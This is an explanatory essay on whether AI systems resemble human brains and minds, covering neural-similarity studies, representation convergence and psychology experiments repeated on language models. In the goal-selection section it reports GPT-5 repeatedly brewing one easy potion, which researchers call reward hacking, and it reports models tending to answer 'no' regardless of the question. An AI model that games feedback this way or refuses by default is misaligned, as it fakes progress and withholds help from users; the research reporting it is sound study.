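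People disagree about how much AI researchers should look to the brain. Hassabis and three colleagues argued in a 2017 review that neuroscience can suggest new algorithms and support existing ones, because finding an algorithm in the brain is a good sign that it could be part of a general intelligence. One of their examples was the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. It stored its experiences and trained on them again later, much as the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, seems to replay recent events.

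Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* makes the best-known case against relying on human examples. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, he wrote, researchers built their own understanding of the task into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. He wanted AI to be able to discover things as people do instead of containing what people have discovered.

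These positions conflict less than they seem. Sutton was mostly criticising attempts to build in human knowledge, such as special rules for chess, and he had helped invent an algorithm inspired by animal learning. He also noted that modern vision networks still use convolution, an idea that goes back to Hubel and Wiesel. Linsley, Feng and Serre attribute the past decade's progress almost entirely to larger networks and more data, which supports Sutton's view. But the design inference requires only that some ideas from the brain be useful, and a few clearly were.

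### How researchers measure likeness

A network and a brain region have different numbers of units, and nobody knows in advance which unit should correspond to which neuron. Researchers therefore show both systems the same stimuli and compare the overall patterns of activity. An invented example with three photographs illustrates the two main methods. The brain region has two neurons, whose activity is measured in spikes per second, and each network compared with it has two units.

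| Photograph | Brain region | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 10, 2 | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.9, 0.3 |
| Rat | 10, 5 | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.1, 0.6 |
| Brick | 2, 2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.5 |

One method is to predict the brain's activity from the network's. The researcher finds weights that convert the network's activity into a neuron's firing rate for some of the pictures, and then tests those weights on the others. For the first neuron and network A, the mouse and the rat give

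0.2a + 1.0b = 10
0.5a + 1.0b = 10

so a is 0 and b is 10. The prediction for the brick is then 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is correct. The same procedure with network B gives weights of about 5.9 and 15.7 and predicts 13 spikes per second for the brick, which is badly wrong.

Real neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so no model could predict them perfectly. Researchers estimate the best score that this noise allows, called the noise ceiling, and report a model's score as a share of it.

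The other method, representational similarity analysis, compares which stimuli each system treats as similar. It describes a system by the distances between its responses to different stimuli (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). In the brain region, for example, the distance between the responses to the mouse and the rat is √(0² + 3²) = 3.

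| Pair | Brain region | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and rat | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Mouse and brick | 8.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Rat and brick | 8.5 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Each of network A's distances is a tenth of the brain's, so the same things are similar in both, even though the network's units do different things from the neurons. In network B, the mouse is closest to the brick, perhaps because both were photographed on grass. The correlation between each network's ranking of the pairs by distance and the brain's is 1 for network A and −0.5 for network B. A random ranking of three pairs has a one in six chance of matching the brain's perfectly, so real studies use many more stimuli.

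This method doesn't require matching units. *Representational maps in the brain* describes how Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and his coworkers used it to compare brain scans of people with recordings from neurons in monkeys.

### Vision networks and the visual cortex

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a strong similarity between artificial networks and the visual cortex. They showed two macaques 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, such as faces, boats and chairs. Each image appeared for a tenth of a second, with the object in front of an unrelated background. The team recorded neural activity at 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the highest area in the brain's pathway for recognising objects, and at 128 sites in V4, the main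 area that feeds into IT.

They then tested thousands of small convolutional networks on the same images. Networks that sorted the objects into categories more accurately also predicted IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among those the team optimised for accuracy. Finally, they built a larger network that matched people's accuracy. Its top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variation in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and the layer below predicted 51.7 per cent in V4. The team used brain recordings only to fit the final weights that convert the network's activity into predictions, not to build the network itself.

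The networks predicted IT better than a hypothetical model that knew every object's category, so getting the right answers doesn't fully explain the match. The networks also shared the layered design that engineers had taken from the visual system. Yamins and colleagues concluded that this design and the demands of the task together produced the match. The study is therefore evidence of convergence between systems that started from similar designs.

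*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among 135 networks, the more accurately a network classified ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the worse it tended to predict IT. We would expect the opposite if improving at the task made networks more like brains. The 2025 paper by Linsley, Feng and Serre puts the start of this decline at about 70 per cent accuracy, where the best networks explained about half of the variation in IT. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that classified images better than people, matched IT no better than a network from 2019.

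The researchers attribute this to which parts of the images the networks rely on. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of a picture they thought most useful for recognising the object. The most accurate networks relied more on other clues, such as background textures and watermarks. The team then trained six networks to rely on the parts people had marked while also learning to classify the images. These six predicted IT better than any of the others.

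The monkeys in the 2023 study saw only 14 images each, though in many positions, and the electrodes were in areas known for responding to faces. This is a narrow sample, but the same decline appeared in three other sets of IT recordings. Learning to recognise objects therefore seems to have made networks work more like the brain for a while, until further training led to other solutions that worked better on the test. The success of the six retrained networks suggests that the decline came from what the networks had learned, rather than from an inability of artificial networks to resemble the visual cortex.

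Other training goals may produce a closer match. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* describes a network that learned to predict its next visual input. The network developed sensitivity to motion and units like Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. It also matched recordings from the visual cortex of mice better than the alternatives the researchers tried. How closely a network resembles the visual system may therefore depend at least as much on what it learns to do as on how well it does it.

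### Language models and the brain's language areas

Language models are a better test of convergence because nobody designed the transformer to resemble the brain. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with recordings from brain areas that respond to language. They used three existing datasets:

- brain scans of people reading short passages
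- recordings from electrodes on the brains of five people reading sentences
- brain scans of five people listening to stories

The best model overall was GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. It predicted the first two datasets almost as well as the noise in the data allowed, and reached 32 per cent of that limit on the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammar, showed no such correlation. The researchers concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

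An untrained GPT2-XL, with random weights, still reached about 51 per cent of the ceiling on average. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that the transformer's design is an important reason for the match with the brain. If they are right, engineers arrived at a brain-like design without trying to.

The scores overstate how well the models predict the recordings. For the passages, the noise ceiling was a correlation of only 0.32 between predictions and recordings, so even a model with a perfect score accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in the recordings (0.32 squared). By comparison, the ceiling in recordings from monkeys' IT can be 0.82, or about 67 per cent of the variation.

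A more serious problem was that Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the fitting and testing sets at random, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to what the person is reading. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a model that contained no language and recorded only which sentences were close together in the same passage. When they divided the data the same way, this model scored higher than GPT2-XL.

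Feghhi and colleagues also found that two facts about each sentence, its length and its position in the passage, explained all of the untrained model's success with the passages. An untrained transformer happens to carry this information. It adds a different set of numbers to each position in the text, and its first layer gives every word a slightly positive average activity, so adding up the activity across a sentence gives a rough word count.

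In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), the same group extended the analysis to all three datasets and tested 45 models. They kept whole passages, sentences or stories out of the fitting data. Simple features then accounted for more than 80 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained in each dataset: position, the number of words and, for the passages, a fixed set of numbers for each word that ignores its context. Among models that take context into account, how well a model predicted the next word no longer correlated significantly with its brain score. Idan Blank co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 study.

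Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge limits to their criticism. Nearly all the studies they reviewed that used other datasets had divided their data properly, and larger studies with more natural stories often find that better next-word predictors match the brain better. Position may also stand in for something linguistic, since a sentence's meaning builds up from word to word. Small, noisy datasets can also put large models at a disadvantage. Their work removes much of the support that one influential study gave to a deep likeness between language models and the brain, but the models still predict brain activity.

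It is less clear what that prediction means. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But neither how surprising each word was nor how much each layer compressed its information could explain which layers predicted the brain best. The paper raises the possibility that the prediction scores mainly reflect word meanings, which both models and brains need to represent. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers another explanation, that learning to predict words produces features useful for many purposes, whether or not the brain learns by prediction. Under either explanation, a language model could predict brain activity without working like a brain.

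*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the brain responses language models predicted poorly mostly involved social and emotional intelligence or physical common sense. Training GPT2-XL further on these subjects improved its predictions. The study used only stories and an old model, so newer models may do better. But it suggests that a model can predict brain responses well on average and still differ from the brain in the areas most relevant to human motives.

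### Do networks converge on the same representations?

Pope argued that AI researchers and evolution had converged on similar ways of learning. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks' representations converge too, approaching a shared statistical model of reality as the networks improve. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are different shadows of one world, so networks trained on either should come to represent it in the same way.

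To test this, they listed each item's nearest neighbours in two networks and measured the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision networks' representations of pictures from Wikipedia with language models' representations of the captions. Better language models matched the vision networks more closely, although they had learned from text.

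The highest score in that comparison was only 0.16 out of 1. If each list contained 10 neighbours out of 1,000 items, two unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of their neighbours by chance. A score of 0.16 would be well above that, but most of the neighbours would still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or reflects important differences.

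"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations suit a network that must do many tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks in general favour simple solutions. The paper suggests that the first pressure also applies to brains, which have to make sense of the same world. It also lists limits. No picture shows everything in the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", and systems built for a single narrow task might not converge at all. AI researchers often try to imitate people, so some of the convergence towards human-like representations may result from their choices.

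By 2026 researchers were disputing how much of the trend was real. Similarity scores can rise by chance when networks are larger or when a comparison picks the best match among many layers. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimated these chance scores by shuffling the data and corrected for them. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend in measures of overall similarity largely disappeared after this correction, but the trend in shared neighbours remained. As networks grew larger, their representations became more alike in which items were close together, but not in how far apart the items were.

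Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best score among many layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity, so that kind of convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge, including those in the human brain, "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what they converge to. Agreement about which items are neighbours is the best-supported part of the claim, but it is a fairly weak kind of likeness.

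Another 2026 paper, *Convergence Without Understanding*, examined language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion adjustable values. The models were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision, but they were not alike in how they turned that input into an answer. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on one measure of overall similarity. The paper attributes much of the likeness to the models' shared design. The measure may also be a poor one, since the similarity it finds between untrained models cannot come from anything they learned.

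Research on navigation shows that two systems can do the same task well in different ways. Rats and other mammals have grid cells, neurons that fire at places arranged in a regular triangular pattern as the animal moves. Several teams had reported that networks trained to track their own position developed similar patterns, which suggested that the task required them. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, found that such networks almost always learned the task but almost never developed grid-like patterns. The patterns appeared when the modellers designed the training targets to produce them.

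In a follow-up, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. A network's match to the brain is therefore weak evidence of convergence if the modellers adjusted their choices until they got it. This objection applies less to Yamins and colleagues' main network, because they chose it for its accuracy.

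### Brette's objection to the brain as computer

The neuroscientist Romain Brette criticises the more basic assumption that the brain is a kind of computer. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* from his 2026 book, he argues that a computer is something a user can program, and that nobody can program a brain.

People who disagree sometimes cite Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed in 1943 that a network of simple on-off neurons can carry out any logical function if someone chooses the right connections. Brette answers that a pile of transistors is not a computer, even though it could compute anything if someone wired it correctly. In McCulloch and Pitts's model, the modeller decides that the weights stay fixed while the network runs and that only the modeller can change them. In the brain, biological processes change the strengths of synapses as well as the activity of neurons,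 and nobody sets those strengths from outside.

He also rejects the idea that evolution programmed the brain. The genome specifies proteins and constrains how the brain develops, but it contains no map of the connections between neurons. The brain is also limited in how it can program itself. Although a cat's synapses change as it learns, it cannot teach itself chess.

Brette's argument barely weakens the possibility inference. Nobody can program the weather either, but computers simulate it. A simulated storm produces no real rain, but a program that solves an equation by simulating a mathematician has still solved the equation. Blocking the inference would require showing that intelligence depends on something a computer cannot reproduce, not just that the brain cannot be programmed.

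His distinction weakens the inference about behaviour more. Developers can copy a network's weights, reset them, or train the same network towards a different goal. They don't choose each weight and often fail to get what they intended, but they still have far more freedom to change a network than an owner has to change a cat. Two networks with the same design could therefore end up with very different motives, depending on what their developers trained them to do.

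### Representing the world alike and wanting different things

Suppose that researchers found a network whose representations matched the brain's perfectly, as network A's do in the example with the mouse, the rat and the brick. Engineers could put that network into two robots, one that catches pests and one that mows lawns without hurting animals. Both robots approach things with high scores and avoid things with low ones. The pest catcher takes its score from the network's second unit, and the mower uses the same number with a minus sign:

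| | Second unit | Pest catcher's score | Mower's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Rat | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Brick | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The pest catcher approaches the animals and the mower avoids them, but the two robots' representations are identical, so both methods of measuring likeness would give them the same score. Two chess players can likewise understand a position equally well and want opposite results.

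Byrnes's distinction between learning and rewards implies that even if AI learned the way brains do, that would not be enough to make it behave as humans do. Temporal-difference learning works the same way whether the reward is a monkey's juice, a user's approval or code that passes its tests.

A system's representations limit which motives it can have. For example, a system that cannot represent what others think of it could not seek status in the way people do. Language models can evidently represent reputation, fear and ambition well enough to write about them, so they have some of the representations that human-like motives require. Experiments on their personas are needed to determine whether they use those representations to guide their own behaviour.

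The brain recordings could not have settled this in any case. Yamins and colleagues recorded from areas that recognise objects, and Schrimpf and colleagues used data from areas that process language. Neither study compared networks with regions such as the hypothalamus, which helps produce hunger, thirst and aggression.

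## Psychological experiments repeated on AI systems

Psychologists learn about people's reasoning and motives mostly from behaviour, by giving many people the same task and recording what they do. Researchers can give a language model the same task in writing, then compare its choices and errors with people's, and the variation between its runs with the variation between people.

A person and a model can match in their average scores, their specific mistakes, or the causes of their answers. Suppose each answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on only about 16 questions (0.4 × 0.4 × 100). If they are wrong on the same 40, something similar may be producing their answers, but the causes could still differ, as with Hyslop's spring and battery clocks. A shared cause is the most useful kind of match for predicting behaviour, because it is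 a reason to expect the match to continue in untested situations.

### Believable conclusions

One of the best-studied human errors is judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is, which psychologists call a content effect. Many people who are told that all students read and that some people who read also write essays agree that some students must write essays. Far fewer agree that some students must be professors when they are told that all students read and that some people who read are professors. The two arguments have the same form, and neither is valid, because the readers in the second premise might not include any students.

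In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022, final version 2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for content effects in several language models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now old. One of their tasks was the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards, such as D, F, 3 and 7, and a rule, such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". To test this rule, a person should turn over the D and the 7, but most people choose the D and the 3. They do much better when the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

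A model's training data may well include this task, which is more than 50 years old and appears in many textbooks. The model could then give a typical human answer, or the correct one, from memory. This is called contamination. To avoid it, Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems and gave them to both people and models.

The models resembled people in several ways. On very easy inferences, both were nearly always right, and content did not significantly affect accuracy. With arguments like the one about students, people and all the models did better when the believable answer was also the logical one. On the Wason task, realistic rules helped people and models, though the advantage was only marginally significant in two of the models. On the two easier tasks, the models tended to struggle with the same individual problems as people, even among problems of the same type, and they were less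 confident on problems that took people longer.

On the Wason task, the models' errors were less similar to people's. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, such as the D and the 3. The models made this mistake less often, but they chose an irrelevant card, such as the F, more often than people did. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which adjusted each answer's probability for how likely the model was to give that answer in general. Without the adjustment, some models' errors looked more human.

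Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The models may have copied the bias from text by people who reason this way, and testing them on new problems does not rule this out. Or people and models may have developed it separately, because relying on what is believable usually works. A valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion, so an absurd conclusion suggests that the argument is invalid or a premise is false. If the models copied the bias, the result is evidence about AI trained on human text. If they developed it separately, we should expect content effects in any system that learns from a mostly believable world. The experiment can't distinguish between these causes, so the researchers propose changing what models are trained on to find out.

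### A model trained on human choices

A more ambitious project aimed to match human behaviour across psychology as a whole. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. They rewrote the experiments as text and trained Llama 3.1, Meta's language model, on this text to predict each participant's next choice. The resulting model, Centaur, keeps Llama's original values unchanged and adds new adjustable ones, increasing the total by 0.15 per cent.

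They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from its training data. In one, a familiar task about spaceships had become a story about magic carpets. In another, people chose among three options rather than two, and a third tested logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had left out of the training data on purpose. Their scores convert into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person actually made:

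| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story (magic carpets) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur shows that a language model can learn to predict people, but it is weak evidence that AI in general will behave like them, because its makers trained it on human choices for that purpose. Llama's results are more direct evidence because it did not have this training. It predicted new participants' choices about as well as models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. However, Llama could see each participant's earlier choices, so it may have done this largely by continuing a pattern.

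Critics suspect that Centaur does the same. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In a second version they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J, and in a third they deleted everything except the list of choices. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks in the first two versions and on two of the four in the third. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat a choice or alternate.

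The result with no text except the choices supports this conclusion, but the result with the false instruction is harder to interpret. The record after the instruction showed a participant who did not always choose J, so anyone predicting that participant's choices had good reason to disregard the instruction. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the information in the instructions. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the wider programme was "not refuted" because Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks, but that they had shifted the burden of proof.

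A different check matters more for inferring that AI will behave as humans do. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from behaving like a person. Suppose someone plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. The first pays out more often until round 50, and the second does after that. The player notices and switches at round 54. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly, but a player who followed it would never switch.

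When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play a game like this by itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. Llama without the extra training predicted choices less well but switched in a more lifelike way. The comparison data for this game came from a standard mathematical model of learning rather than from real people. But Centaur also differed from real people in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where players must work out a sorting rule and notice when it changes. It made far more errors than people do, both by sticking to old rules and by losing track of correct ones.

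The two teams disagree about the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play it unaided and found that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining choices did not affect Centaur's play the way it affects people's. Both could be right, since a player can earn about as much as people do while choosing differently.

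Centaur also differs from people by outperforming them. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics had pointed to its superhuman reaction times and its ability to recall far more digits than people can. Limited memory probably causes many human errors, so a system without that limit is unlikely to make them for the same reason. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment by cognitive scientists, describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. The lack of human cognition would not matter to someone who only wants to predict what an AI will do if its behaviour reliably matched people's, but the card-sorting errors suggest that it does not.

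### Choosing goals

In most of these experiments, the researcher tells the participant what to aim for. But predictions that AI will seek status or survival are about the goals it will choose when it has a choice. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models in a game where the players choose their own goals.

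In the alchemy game, a player chooses one of six potions to brew on each turn and then picks ingredients in order. Each potion has one correct recipe of two or four ingredients, and the flask fills only if the player gets it right. Some recipes contain parts of others, so learning one can help with the next. After 12 practice turns, players have 144 turns in which they may brew whatever they like. They then take a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others. People received no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes.

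Each model played a written version 50 times. The table gives the averages:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recipes during free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Correct on the two new potions | 15% | 9% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
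| Chose the same potion as last time | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Variety of potions chosen (entropy) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

Entropy measures how evenly a player spreads their choices. It is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of turns spent on each potion. It is 0 for a player who brews only one potion and ln 6, or about 1.79, for a player who brews all six equally often.

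People typically worked through the potions, learned several recipes and then rehearsed them in rotation. GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and brewed it repeatedly. Its median score was 100 per cent in free choice and 17 per cent in the surprise test, which is what a player who knew one recipe out of six would get. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited a known solution to keep getting positive feedback. That term may be a little harsh, because the instructions never told the models to learn all the recipes, and repeating a sure success is sensible if the only aim is to fill flasks. But people had no more reason to learn the recipes than the models did, and most of them still learned several.

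Claude chose two-ingredient potions 62 per cent of the time on average, almost exactly as often as people did, but this average is misleading. In all 50 runs, its most frequent choice was the first potion on the list, and it rarely chose any other, so whether it brewed a two-ingredient potion probably depended on which potion was listed first. In the median run, it chose two-ingredient potions every time.

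Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most human-like. It resembled people in how often it chose easy potions and how often it repeated itself, and it sometimes brewed the potions in rotation. It was also much more consistent than people were, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across its scores in the surprise test, compared with 32 among people. This is partly to be expected, because 50 runs of one model are more like one person playing 50 times than like 50 people. But the consistency matters for prediction, because a company can run thousands of copies of the same model, and they may all make the same choice where people would choose differently.

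No model tested recipes as people did. Many people tried the ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen (first and second, first and third, and so on), so they didn't have to remember every failed attempt. People made about 13 of these ordered tries on average, while no model averaged as many as 4. The models could reread the whole history of the game, so they had less need for this method. But when the researchers shortened the history to imitate human memory, ordered testing did not increase.

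These differences could have come from the format of the test rather than from the models' tendencies, so the team varied it in several ways:

- Asking three of the models to reason step by step raised their scores during free choice, but GPT-5 still got only 32 per cent in the surprise test.
- Telling models to act as university students in a psychology study changed little for most of them. Gemini rotated through the potions about 10 times, compared with twice for people and 1.6 times for Gemini without the instruction.
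- GPT-5.4, a newer model, played the original game through a web browser. It differed from people on every measure except which position on the menu it preferred.
- Changing the potions to acrobatic moves raised Claude's success during free choice from 7 to 45 per cent.

The last result shows that Claude's poor performance in the original game was not simply due to a lack of ability, and anyone who had seen only the potions version would have badly underestimated it. Claude's preference for repeating a goal was more stable, since it repeated its previous choice even more often in the acrobatic version (96 per cent of the time).

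The team also ran a different game, in which players fill fishing nets and tend to stick with one kind of catch even after a different kind has become more profitable. On a scale where 0 is ideal, positive scores mean giving up too late and negative scores mean giving up too early, people scored 3.2, Gemini 2.5, Qwen 2.7 and GPT-5 4.6. Centaur, the model trained on human choices, scored −1.7. Claude switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each.

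Gemini's similarity to people in the second game might be due to contamination, because the original human data were public and Google may have trained the model on them. Contamination is unlikely to explain the difference from people in the main finding, because training on descriptions of how people play should make a model's choices more human-like.

I think this study is stronger evidence about the behaviour inference than the ones on reasoning, because it measures what systems do when nobody sets the goal. Its main weakness is that the goals were potions, and little depended on them. The models also date from 2025 or early 2026, and Gemini's results suggest that better training may bring some human-like choices of goals. Still, the five models differed greatly from one another as well as from people, so any single prediction about how intelligent systems choose goals would have been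 poor.

### The same bias at a different strength

An AI can share a human tendency but show it more or less strongly. People tend to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. In their first study, also described in the preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, they gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and a representative sample of 285 Americans.

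The models also showed omission bias, more strongly than people did, and usually endorsed doing nothing. They were more altruistic than people when a dilemma set someone's own interests against those of a group. In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues again found the stronger omission bias. They also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" whatever the question, which people did not do. Such a model might say no when a doctor asks whether to continue a treatment, and no again when the doctor asks whether to stop it.

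Predictions based on human behaviour would have got the direction of these models' omission bias right but its size wrong, and would have missed their bias towards "no". The causes could also differ. People may feel more to blame for harm they actively cause, while a chatbot may have learned that cautious advice gets better ratings.

A researcher who asks every question in the same form could mistake a bias towards "no" for a moral view. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgements could not be upheld.

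Personality questionnaires have a similar problem. A person who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet", but someone who tends to agree with everything will say yes to both. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) attributes much of the apparent difference in personality between models to such response habits. Among 46 models of different sizes, the habit was slightly weaker in the larger ones, but not significantly. It was weaker in the most capable commercial models, but still stronger than in the average person. A high anxiety score on one of these questionnaires is therefore poor evidence that a model will act anxiously.

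### Whether likeness grows with capability

Models mostly seem to make fewer human-like reasoning errors as they improve, which is evidence against the idea that human-like behaviour comes with intelligence. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that earlier GPT models made intuitive mistakes resembling people's, and that these mistakes largely disappeared in ChatGPT. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models and found answers consistent with a human bias in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of cases, with larger models showing up to 39.5 per cent less bias.

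Newer models can also differ from people without becoming unbiased. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) tested how well models could predict changes in people's biases when a conversation made heavy demands on their attention. GPT-4.1 did best, and GPT-5, a generally more capable model, did worst. In one condition, GPT-5 tended to predict the opposite of what people did, though this result was only marginally significant. Because the models were asked to predict people's behavior rather than act naturally, a poor score shows that a model failed to model human limits, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model lacks similar limits.

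The trend isn't uniform across biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of models that reason at length before answering, reviews earlier work in which two such models resisted the effects of a question's wording but showed no comparable improvement on other biases. It also cites evidence that training a model to follow instructions can introduce new biases. The finding in the title of *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) suggests that some of the decline in likeness comes from how developers turn a model into an assistant rather than from greater capability.

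*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) separates questions about beliefs, such as how likely something is, from questions about preferences, such as how much risk to accept. Advanced large models often answered the belief questions rationally, but larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions. This would be expected if training removes errors on questions that have a correct answer. Such training makes a model better at estimating probabilities, but there is no correct amount to dislike a loss, so the preferences it learned from human text may remain. If this pattern holds, a decline in human-like errors is no reason to expect human-like preferences to decline too.

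### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel describe this mixture of likeness and difference in general terms in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it is like ours, and strange to the degree that it is not. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. They expect AI to be strange both outwardly and inwardly, combining superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, such as language models' well-known mistakes in simple arithmetic.

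They mainly argue against the idea that all minds fit on one scale, with narrow AI below humans and superintelligence above. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Suppose a person scores 9 for everyday vision and 3 for mental arithmetic, while a machine scores 4 and 10. If the two skills count equally, the machine averages 7 and the person 6, but these averages are reversed if vision counts twice as much.

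This argument is weaker where an AI outdoes people at nearly everything. If the machine scored 10 on both skills, it would be ahead under any weighting of the two. A single scale is also useful when abilities are correlated, because a test of one then helps predict the others. IQ tests may work in people partly for this reason. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the correlation holds within one species and that nobody should assume it for AI, which again raises the problem of generalizing from a single kind of mind.

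Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the same reasoning to defend AI against some of its critics. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Critics have taken this as proof that the programs understand nothing. But a team led by Andrew Ilyas found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence. A system's general intelligence therefore can't be judged from a single bizarre error, which shows a blind spot, or from a high IQ score, which shows only that it is good at IQ tests.

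Their account fits the experiments on goals better than those on content effects, where the models' outward behavior resembled people's, even in which problems they found hard. It also predicts little on its own, since calling an AI strange implies only that it will differ from people, not how. GPT-5's habit of brewing one potion more than a hundred times looks strange next to what people did, but much less surprising in a system whose training rewarded it for completing tasks.

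## Experiments that change how an AI is trained

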